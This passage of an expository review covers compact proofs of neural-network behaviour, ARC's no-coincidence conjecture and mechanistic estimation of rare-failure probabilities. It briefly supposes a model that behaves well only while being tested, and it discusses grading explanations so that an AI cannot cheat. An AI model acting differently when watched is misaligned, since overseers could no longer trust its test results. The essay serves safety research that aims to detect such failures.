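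In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan raised the comparison with random testing, and Gross gave a second reason to want proofs. If one AI system explains how another works, people need to grade the explanation in a way the first system can't cheat, and a short proof with a tight bound would be hard to fake. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since the bound reflects an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects its simplicity.

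Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its "unexplained dimensions", the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Brute force uses no such assumptions, so it leaves all 64 output scores unexplained for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof replaces these with three 64-by-64 tables and two small ones, a total of 12,800 numbers. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

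This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure counts what a program has to enumerate, and enumeration also makes a proof long. A comparison between networks at a fixed proof length is more convincing. Some of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as "rank one", meaning a single pattern generates the whole table. In a typical network, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Networks with a higher ratio, for which the simplification is more accurate, had tighter bounds. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

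Failing to shorten a proof can also reveal a gap in understanding. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying step with little computation, because they don't know how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries. They acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the networks.

### Small errors that compound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. Each matrix consists of one or two strong patterns and a remainder that looks random. The strong patterns together produce the preference for larger numbers. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the four remainders together change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is roughly a quarter of the difference between the scores of consecutive numbers, which is about 7.

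The shortest proofs have to bound this noise without multiplying out the matrices. One way is to find the largest factor by which each of the four remainders can stretch a vector, then multiply these factors, which are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. This leads to a bound of about 43, more than six steps, so it doesn't rule out the network paying more attention to 34 than to 40. A cruder version, which keeps only one pattern from each matrix, overestimates the error so badly that the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

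The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that each matrix stretches the direction that the previous one stretched most. Random-looking matrices almost never line up like that, but it is hard to prove that four particular matrices don't without computing their product. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. In a deeper network, the overestimates would multiply. If the estimate for each of three layers were 23 times too large, as it is here, the combined estimate would be about 12,000 times too large.

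Gross conceded to Filan that multiplying a few matrices together is feasible even in a large model. The difficulty comes from nonlinear functions between the matrices, because there is no longer a single product to compute. A program has to account for the different ways the nonlinear functions could interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

Gross's simplest example of the difficulty uses random vectors instead of a network. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Suppose we have 10,000 of them with 1,000 entries each. The obvious way to confirm that no two point in similar directions is to take the dot product of all of the roughly 50 million pairs, at 1,000 multiplications each. That takes about 50 billion multiplications to check a list of 10 million entries. He says a substantially faster check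 would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone had chosen the vectors systematically so that a formula bounds their overlap.

Part of the noise in one circuit may be useful signal in another. Developers could train a network to suppress noise that does nothing, but removing this noise would damage the other circuit. Gross suggests rearranging networks so that their design ensures properties that now hold by luck. ARC instead proposes replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate, which is no longer a proof.

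### From maximums to modular addition and beyond

Gross has since helped extend the method to networks with nonlinear layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as points on circles, but they either left the nonlinear layer unexplained or listed its output for every input, which does not compress the layer's computation.

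In the new explanation, the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to roughly the right area. The curve repeats after a full turn of the circle, so shifting the starting point doesn't change the area. The same argument therefore covers every possible answer, and the only remaining step is to show that the approximate area is positive.

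Gross told Filan that the proof for this layer takes roughly as many operations as the number of weights plus the number of inputs, instead of the two multiplied together. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 operations instead of 100 million. He also said the bounds were not very tight. The researchers know which rectangles the network uses, but not why the rectangles' errors cancel as well as they do.

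*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a broader family of tasks, in which a network combines operations such as rotations and reflections. Its proofs support the proposed explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs fail do not fit the explanation, so a failed bound can also be informative. Nearly all the work in these proofs goes into bounding the gap between an idealised network and the trained one. Gross reported that the techniques for bounding this gap carried over unchanged from Max-of-K to both later projects.

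Proving such bounds for language models is much harder. In early 2025, Gross was advising a project based on crosscoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations at all its layers as combinations of a few "features" from a large collection. A proof could then examine pairs of features instead of every input. Gross thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, but hoped the largest error terms would show where features interact and the explanation is incomplete.

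The more recent *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower guarantee. It takes one input and bounds every value a transformer could compute when that input changes by a limited amount. These bounds can be used to certify, for example, that the same few tokens still receive the most attention. A certificate like this shows that an observation about one input also holds for nearby inputs, but it doesn't bound the model's accuracy over a whole distribution.

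So far, the non-trivial accuracy bounds published with this method seem to cover only small networks trained on toy mathematical tasks. GPT-3 has about 20 million times as many weights as the Max-of-4 networks.

### Whether the method can scale

Gross told Filan that he had not met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He was encouraged by how little understanding it took to avoid the exponential computation that brute force requires in Max-of-K. He also argued that a network can only generalise if it treats many inputs alike, and a proof can group those inputs together. In a language model, these might be sentences that differ only in a synonym or a capital letter. Developers could help by retraining a model to match the parts of its behaviour that researchers already understand.

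Without such retraining, he does not expect useful proofs about the models that companies deploy. At most, he foresees running a model on every input in a dataset and merging a few nearly identical cases. He said existing interpretability work is "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs, though he thinks it has done well at discovering interesting structure.

Filan questioned whether a proven bound on average performance would help with safety, since the worrying failures are rare or look like successes. Gross replied that a theorem could cover a much broader distribution, such as all sequences up to some length, and use a second model to judge whether each output is harmful. He argued that the second model need not be fully trustworthy, because a sufficiently short proof would also show why the outputs look safe.

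The broader distribution doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. Since nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, a model proven to behave well on 99.999% of them could still fail on every sentence a person might write. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the meaningful sentences separately, and nobody has precisely described that set.

For most high-stakes uses, Gross would rather prove things about an AI system's output than about the system itself. A language model could write a small conventional program to do the job, along with a proof that a computer can check. The program would need less compute than the model and be far easier to reason about.

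## The conjecture that every outrageous coincidence in a circuit has a checkable explanation

A short proof about a network needs a reason for the network's behaviour that is much shorter than a list of its inputs. Mathematicians face a similar question about numbers such as π. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimals, yet mathematicians widely believe it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes how Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, justifies such beliefs. There is no apparent reason for one digit to be more common than the others, and without a reason an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's general no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

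Suppose that 11% of the first million decimals were 3s. A random string of that length would contain about 100,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations too many. According to the principle, the excess would have an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

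The principle also differs from ordinary induction, which would lead us to expect the excess of 3s to continue in the next million digits. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might not apply beyond the early digits.

Eric Neyman, now a researcher at ARC, restated the principle for circuits in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024): if a circuit does something surprising, a short deductive argument explains it. A precise version must specify what counts as surprising, what counts as an argument, and who checks the argument.

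### The conjecture

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit can run backwards. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. C has the property P (unrelated to the complexity class) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For example, when n is 1, a circuit that flips its last bit has the property, because every input ending in 0 gives an output ending in 1.

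The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and satisfies two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. Aaronson's talk mentions circuits of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, but the conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits. As a commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* noticed, such a circuit always maps the all-zero string to itself, so it never has property P, and a verifier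 that rejects everything would satisfy both conditions.

### How outrageous the coincidence is

Suppose a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros. These chances are almost independent, so the probability that it never happens is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

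For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1/1,024 chance of violating the property. We would expect about 1,024 violations, and the probability that there are none is about 10^(−445).

Real circuits have property P more often than random permutations do. The circuit that flips every bit, for example, has it for an obvious reason. But large circuits should almost never have it by luck. At n = 20, describing one of ARC's circuits takes at most about 230,000 bits, so there are at most about 2^230,000 of them. A random permutation has the property with probability about 2^(−1,500,000), so if every circuit behaved like a freshly drawn permutation, we would expect none of them to have it. For smaller circuits, at n = 10, the description takes about 26,000 bits and the probability is about 2^(−1,477), so many could have the property by luck. Luck stops being a plausible explanation at around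 n = 17.

Jacob Hilton of ARC used this comparison to answer a commenter who argued that most mathematical facts are arbitrary. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each should occur 1% of the time, about ten will occur, and they need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too improbable to expect by chance among that many candidates.

The verifier must accept every circuit that has property P, so it can meet the second condition only if fewer than 1% of random circuits have P. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a theorem by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of random reversible circuits are exponentially close to independent. If the outputs for any two inputs were exactly independent, the number of violations would have a mean of 2^n and a variance slightly below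 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of no violations would then be at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is just under 2^(−n). This bound is far larger than e^(−2^n), but it is below 1% once n reaches 7.

### Why ordinary circuits did not work

ARC first considered circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property of always outputting 1. This failed for two reasons. The first is that deep random circuits made of ordinary gates don't behave like random functions. An "and" gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so it discards information. After enough layers, most random circuits output the same bit whatever the input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Reversible gates avoid this because they never merge two inputs into one.

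The second reason is that the verifier wouldn't need an explanation. It could ignore the advice and test C on seven inputs. If C behaved like a random function, all seven would give 1 with probability 1/128, which is below 1%.

ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the circuit never outputs n zeros. A violation now occurs on only about one input in 2^n, so a few tests almost never find one. But ordinary random circuits still tend to collapse to constant outputs, so ARC switched to reversible circuits. It is willing to revise the conjecture again if somebody finds a way for the verifier to succeed by testing alone.

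An even earlier version concerned triangles in random graphs. Take three groups of n points and join each pair of points from different groups with probability n^(−1/2). With 10,000 points in each group, this joins about one pair in a hundred, and we expect about a million triangles, give or take 2,000. A graph with ten million or more would be an outrageous coincidence. The no-coincidence principle is a theorem in this setting. For graphs with slightly more than n^1.75 triangles, short advice makes a linear-time verifier accept. A slower verifier could count the triangles instead. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, a hard-to-compute relative of the determinant. According to an ARC researcher in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the proofs worked for uninteresting reasons, which suggested that these settings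 were too simple to test the idea.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false. To see why, take any ordinary circuit D that maps n bits to one bit. Build a reversible circuit C′ that takes three blocks x, y and z of n bits each:

- If D(x) = 1, C′ outputs (x, y, z).
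- If D(x) = 0, C′ outputs (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit flipped.

C′ is reversible because applying it twice restores the input. When the last block z of the input is all zeros, the output ends in n ones if D(x) = 0 and in n zeros if D(x) = 1. The second case violates property P. So C′ has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning D(x) = 0 for every x. ARC wrote "satisfiable" in its footnote, which must be a mistake, since that version would make the problem NP-hard instead of coNP-hard.

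Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP. A perfect verifier would therefore provide short, checkable proofs for every "no" answer to a problem in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier exists, because property P is in coNP, since one bad input refutes it.

Requiring the verifier to reject only 99% of random circuits makes its job much easier. It only has to detect something non-random about a circuit that could give it property P, without establishing that the circuit has P. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n bits in no discernible way. Only 2^n cases now matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property. ARC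 expects it to accept the rest too, because no other structure distinguishes them. The 1% allowance covers these mistakes because almost no random circuit leaves a third of its wires untouched.

Acceptance therefore means that a circuit might plausibly have the property. In ARC's terms, the advice is a heuristic argument, a structured estimate that may be wrong, and V checks such arguments. Such a verifier would be a step towards a formal theory of heuristic arguments.

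### The version for random neural networks

Reversible circuits don't look much like AI models, but Aaronson also states the conjecture for a neural network with 2n input bits and n real-valued outputs. He credits it to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. The task is to distinguish a network with random Gaussian weights from one that has at least one positive output for every input. An all-negative output stands for a catastrophe. If each output of a random network is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, each input has a 2^(−n) chance of causing a catastrophe. There are 2^(2n) inputs, so the probability that none of them causes a catastrophe is again about e^(−2^n).

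This calculation assumes that a random network gives unrelated outputs for different inputs, and many random networks don't. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which ones do. Their networks have n neurons per layer, ℓ layers, no bias terms and Gaussian weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between the values they produce at a neuron before the activation function σ. In the limit of infinite width, the correlation at the next layer is

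c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson expand σ in Hermite polynomials, a standard family for calculations with Gaussians, and this turns c into a power series:

c(k) = w₀ + w₁k + w₂k² + …

The coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first is w₀ = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]. If σ averages to zero on Gaussian input, w₀ is zero. Unless σ is linear, w₁ is then less than 1, so the correlation shrinks towards zero exponentially fast as the signal passes through the layers. If the average is not zero, w₀ is positive, and even two uncorrelated inputs become correlated.

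For example, ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one more layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. After many layers, the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting the average from ReLU reverses the effect, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. The table applies the formula to several functions.

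| Activation function | Average on Gaussian input | Correlation after many layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.40 | 1 |
| Logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.50 | 1 |
| ReLU − 1/√π | −0.17 | about 0.29 |
| ReLU − 1/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 0 | 0 |

In his talk, Aaronson subtracts 1/√π from ReLU, but the correct constant is 1/√(2π), as in the paper. He also says that "the usual sigmoid function" has a mean of zero. This is true of tanh, which is also S-shaped, but not of the logistic function, which is what "sigmoid" usually means.

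The theorem applies only to very wide networks. At finite width n, the distribution of outputs differs from a Gaussian by terms of order 1/n, which can grow with depth. For most activation functions, Dunbar and Aaronson need a width exponential in the depth, so a network 10,000 neurons wide could have only a small multiple of nine layers. They also use an approximation from earlier work that drops terms of order 1/n² and assume these terms remain small, so the result is less rigorous than a theorem proved from first principles.

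The theorem also does not establish that the coincidence is rare. It shows that the outputs are within a polynomially small distance of independence, such as 1/n, but the catastrophe has a probability of 2^(−n) per input. An error of 1/n could hide any effect of that size. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that random reversible circuits still do better here, because their outputs are exponentially close to independent. Networks might need exponential width to match them.

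The version of the conjecture printed in their paper also needs a correction. It uses networks with n outputs and the 2^n inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1. Each input has a 2^(−n) chance of making every output negative, so we would expect this to happen for one input per random network, and about 37% of random networks would have no such input. A verifier that accepts all of that 37% can't reject 99% of random networks. The 2n-bit inputs in Aaronson's talk avoid this problem.

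### Why people believe it or doubt it

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle. If a fact about a circuit is far too improbable to be luck, something in the circuit's structure ought to explain it. ARC also has some experimental evidence from one of its researchers, who reported that when they sampled small reversible circuits with property P, the reason each circuit had P was obvious from looking at it. The researcher acknowledged that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. Simple reasons are likely to dominate in small circuits because there is little room for complicated ones, so I give this evidence little weight.

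Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that a network with the unlikely property might, by default, have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Deliberate obfuscation would not refute the conjecture. Suppose an engineer takes a circuit with an obvious reason for having property P and scrambles it with an obfuscator. The advice could consist of the original circuit, the obvious reason, and the obfuscator's random bits. The verifier would run the obfuscator again and check that it produces the scrambled circuit. So a short explanation exists, even if only the engineer could find it. A counterexample would need circuits that are just as unreadable but have no simple origin of this kind. Aaronson doubts the conjecture and ARC believes it, so in effect they are making opposite guesses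 about whether such circuits exist.

Another objection comes from logic. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so a commenter argued that some outrageous coincidences must have no short proof. ARC replied that the advice need not be a proof, because the verifier only has to separate circuits that might have property P from random ones. That is correct, but the commenter answered that any system of heuristic arguments will have its own blind spots, and nobody has shown that these exclude circuits with property P.

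The conjecture would be difficult to prove or refute. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

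An explicit family of circuits with a proof that they all have property P also couldn't refute the conjecture, because that proof has a fixed length and could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. A refutation would have to show that every verifier misses some circuit, though it needn't identify the circuit. A more realistic goal is to refute the conjecture under a hardness assumption. No proof or refutation of either version seems to have appeared by October 2026. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and, when publishing it, said it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

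### Making the verifier stricter

The figure of 99% is arbitrary, and raising it is one way to test the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) shows how to build a stricter verifier from a given one, under an extra assumption.

A circuit is a false accept if it lacks property P but some advice makes V accept it. That advice and an input that violates the property together form a short proof that the circuit is a false accept, so recognising false accepts is in NP. Recognising circuits that lack property P is NP-complete, so there is a polynomial-time translation f such that C is a false accept exactly when f(C) lacks property P.

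The new verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. If C has property P, it is not a false accept, so f(C) also has P and the old verifier accepts both. If C is a false accept, f(C) lacks P, so the new verifier wrongly accepts C only if the old one also wrongly accepts f(C).

De Bona assumes that, at every round, some translation makes this second mistake happen with probability at most 1 − δ, for a fixed positive δ. After m rounds, the rate of false accepts is at most

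0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

With δ = 1/2, fourteen rounds bring it below one in a million. But if each translation can square the size of the circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time. After fourteen rounds, a verifier that originally took n² steps could take n^32,768 steps, which is still polynomial but too many for any computer to run.

The extra assumption could fail because the translation might preserve whatever feature of a false accept causes the verifier to err. The second check would then add nothing. De Bona suggests that translating through an unrelated problem would probably remove this feature, but this is unproven.

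If the verifier could eliminate false accepts in a reasonable running time, NP would equal coNP, which would be strong evidence against the conjecture. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but the argument does not establish this because the running time grows without limit as the permitted rate of false accepts, ε, shrinks. Hilton replied that a version in which the running time grows exponentially in 1/ε seems plausible to him. Even if De Bona's result held without the extra assumption, it would not much reduce Hilton's confidence in the principle. If the running time instead depended only on a modest power of log(1/ε), the verifier could eliminate false accepts in reasonable time, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size and ε could be made too small to allow even one false accept.

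### What an answer would say about interpretability

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is an apparent coincidence. GPT-4 predicts text far better than a network with random weights, and ARC wants to explain this completely from the network's structure. It believes such explanations exist because of the general no-coincidence principle, and says its research agenda depends partly on this belief. If the conjecture were false for a relevant reason, ARC might change direction.

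These explanations need not make sense to people. ARC wants algorithms to use them, for example to estimate the probability of a very rare failure or to flag an input on which a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. An explanation might include many facts the model has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". One commenter objected that most of a language model's performance comes from such knowledge, so a complete explanation of its accuracy could be of little use for judging whether the model is dangerous.

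Property P is closer to a safety claim than ARC's own example, which is that GPT-4 predicts text well. Testing GPT-4 on a sample of text can confirm that, just as testing seven inputs could check the first version of the conjecture. Property P means that something never happens across an exponentially large set of inputs, and sampling can't confirm that.

Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure and that interpretability is feasible. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. The second inference seems too strong. A refutation would show that every verifier misses some circuits, but those circuits might be extremely rare, and training might never produce them. A trained network, unlike an arbitrary circuit, also has a history of small improvements.

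The first inference has a similar weakness, because the conjecture limits the verifier's mistakes only on random circuits, and a trained network is not random. A verifier could satisfy both conditions while accepting every trained network, including the dangerous ones, because they all have visible structure. To support a safety claim, the verifier would also have to distinguish structure that prevents a failure from structure that only makes it possible for the failure not to occur.

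The conjecture is that a short explanation π exists, but it puts no limit on how long finding π takes. This matters because π is useful only if someone can find it. A 1,000-bit π has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, and trying them all could be the best method even if the conjecture is true. ARC hopes to avoid this search by building the explanation during training. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the previous explanation may need only a small update.

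## Estimating a network's average output without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly wants explanations of networks so that it can calculate how often a network will do something terrible. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a training scheme that depends on this calculation. A detector C, perhaps built from several language models, labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0). One optimiser searches for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while another adjusts M to make them rare. Both depend on the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D, which is the probability of a catastrophe.

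The usual way to estimate an average is to run the model on many random inputs, but this works badly for rare failures. Suppose that C detects a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the structure of M and D makes the three independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, which would take about 30 years at a billion runs per second. Knowing that the conditions are independent, we can instead estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, for a total of 3 million runs. This estimate would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once in a million runs. Measuring each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million runs per condition, which is still easily feasible.

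ARC wants an algorithm that uses the network's weights and an explanation written in a formal language to derive facts such as this independence. The explanation may be as long as the network.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its algorithms against ordinary sampling. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. ARC believes that an algorithm can do at least this well in the same time by analyzing the network's weights, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

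In the formal version, a network M_θ with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a remainder x. The principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that three conditions hold for every ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
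- G is mechanistic.

Without the context c, the principle would be trivial, because π could contain the answer. If c might be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, π cannot hold a separate answer for each, so it has to contain something more general about the network. But the error bound is an average over contexts, so G may be badly wrong in a few of them. ARC asks only for good answers to questions that nobody has chosen adversarially, which may not be enough for a safety test.

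"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. This is a serious gap because ordinary sampling already satisfies the first two conditions on average, so only the third makes the principle a substantive claim. Until somebody defines the word, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, though researchers can still test it on particular problems where they agree about what counts as mechanistic.

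*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the informal rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output on only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, then by the no-coincidence principle there should be a short explanation, and the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation.

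Estimating a network's average output without running it is useful if the model behaves well whenever it is being tested. Sampling would make such a model look safe, but its good test results would hardly affect a mechanistic estimate.

The rule can also give better answers in ordinary mathematics. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. We check 1,000 of them at random and find 480 values of +1 and 520 of −1. Sampling would give an estimate of −40/1,000 = −0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the values as independent coin flips would give −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far closer. ARC allows the estimator to check randomly chosen numbers,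 as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

Whether a mechanistic estimator could always match sampling is less clear. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits that looks as if it should output 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, π can specify the resulting correlations. If instead the output depends on only the first 10 bits and happens to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings, π can specify which bits matter, and the estimator can check every setting.

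If the estimator had time to check only 512 of the outputs, it would count the others as 50/50. Its expected squared error would be 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for a sampler that made 512 random checks. The error is only four times smaller because the unchecked outputs have no structure to exploit. This is why ARC claims only that its estimators can match sampling in general, though it hopes they will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

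### Following a distribution through the layers

Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, passes a description of all the inputs at once through the network, without running it on any particular input. The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the neurons' values. The second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how far each value spreads and how pairs of values vary together. A third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of the average of XYZ that the lower orders don't account for:

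E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so a distribution's higher cumulants measure how far it departs from a Gaussian.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron first computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. This sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron then applies ReLU. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average after ReLU is

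μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. Here μ = 0 and s = 1, so the average is φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The average square is 1/2, because ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The third cumulant is about 0.33, which shows that the output is no longer Gaussian.

A second neuron computes 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ before ReLU. This sum is independent of the first one, so the two outputs A and B are independent and have the same cumulants. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(A − B). The difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If we keep only means and covariances, we treat A − B as a Gaussian and estimate the neuron's average output as 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high, mostly because A and B are both zero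 a quarter of the time, which a Gaussian can't represent. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

The errors are much smaller in a wide network, because a sum of many independent quantities is nearly Gaussian. If the last neuron combined 256 such outputs, half with a positive sign and half with a negative sign, the Gaussian estimate would be off by about 0.04%.

The full algorithm alternates between two kinds of step. The first, multiplying by a weight matrix, changes the cumulants according to simple, exact formulas. For example, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. The second, applying the activation function, requires an approximation because the exact result would depend on cumulants of every order. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls methods of this type deduction–projection estimators, because they perform one step of a computation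 exactly and then simplify the result before it becomes too complex. ARC uses the same approach for other problems, such as estimating permanents of random matrices.

### A theorem for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm that provably beats sampling. Their networks are MLPs with n neurons in every layer, no bias terms and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Given the weights of one such network, the algorithm estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs. Most earlier theory of random networks, including Dunbar and Aaronson's, instead fixes the inputs and averages over the weights.

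A careless version of the algorithm fails. If two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c before ReLU, their covariance afterwards is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

In a network 256 neurons wide, c is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, so the terms after these two are negligible. For a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, and the two terms add up to 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341. Widening the network doesn't close this gap. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once by expanding powers of the activation function instead. When they track cumulants up to an odd order, they also keep one number that summarises the next order. In experiments without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider.

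With the adjustments, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. An n-neuron layer has n^K cumulants of order K, or about 17 million for n = 256 and K = 3. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form that stores them using on the order of n^(K−1) numbers and cuts running time by a factor of n.

The basic algorithm provably achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. The factorised version takes only O(n/ε²), provided that ε² is O(1/n²). For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that is a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors.

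The theorem holds for any fixed depth as the width grows, but it doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the algorithm performs better. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof. Unlike the compact proofs for Max-of-K, it bounds only the error averaged over random weights, so an individual network might have a much larger error.

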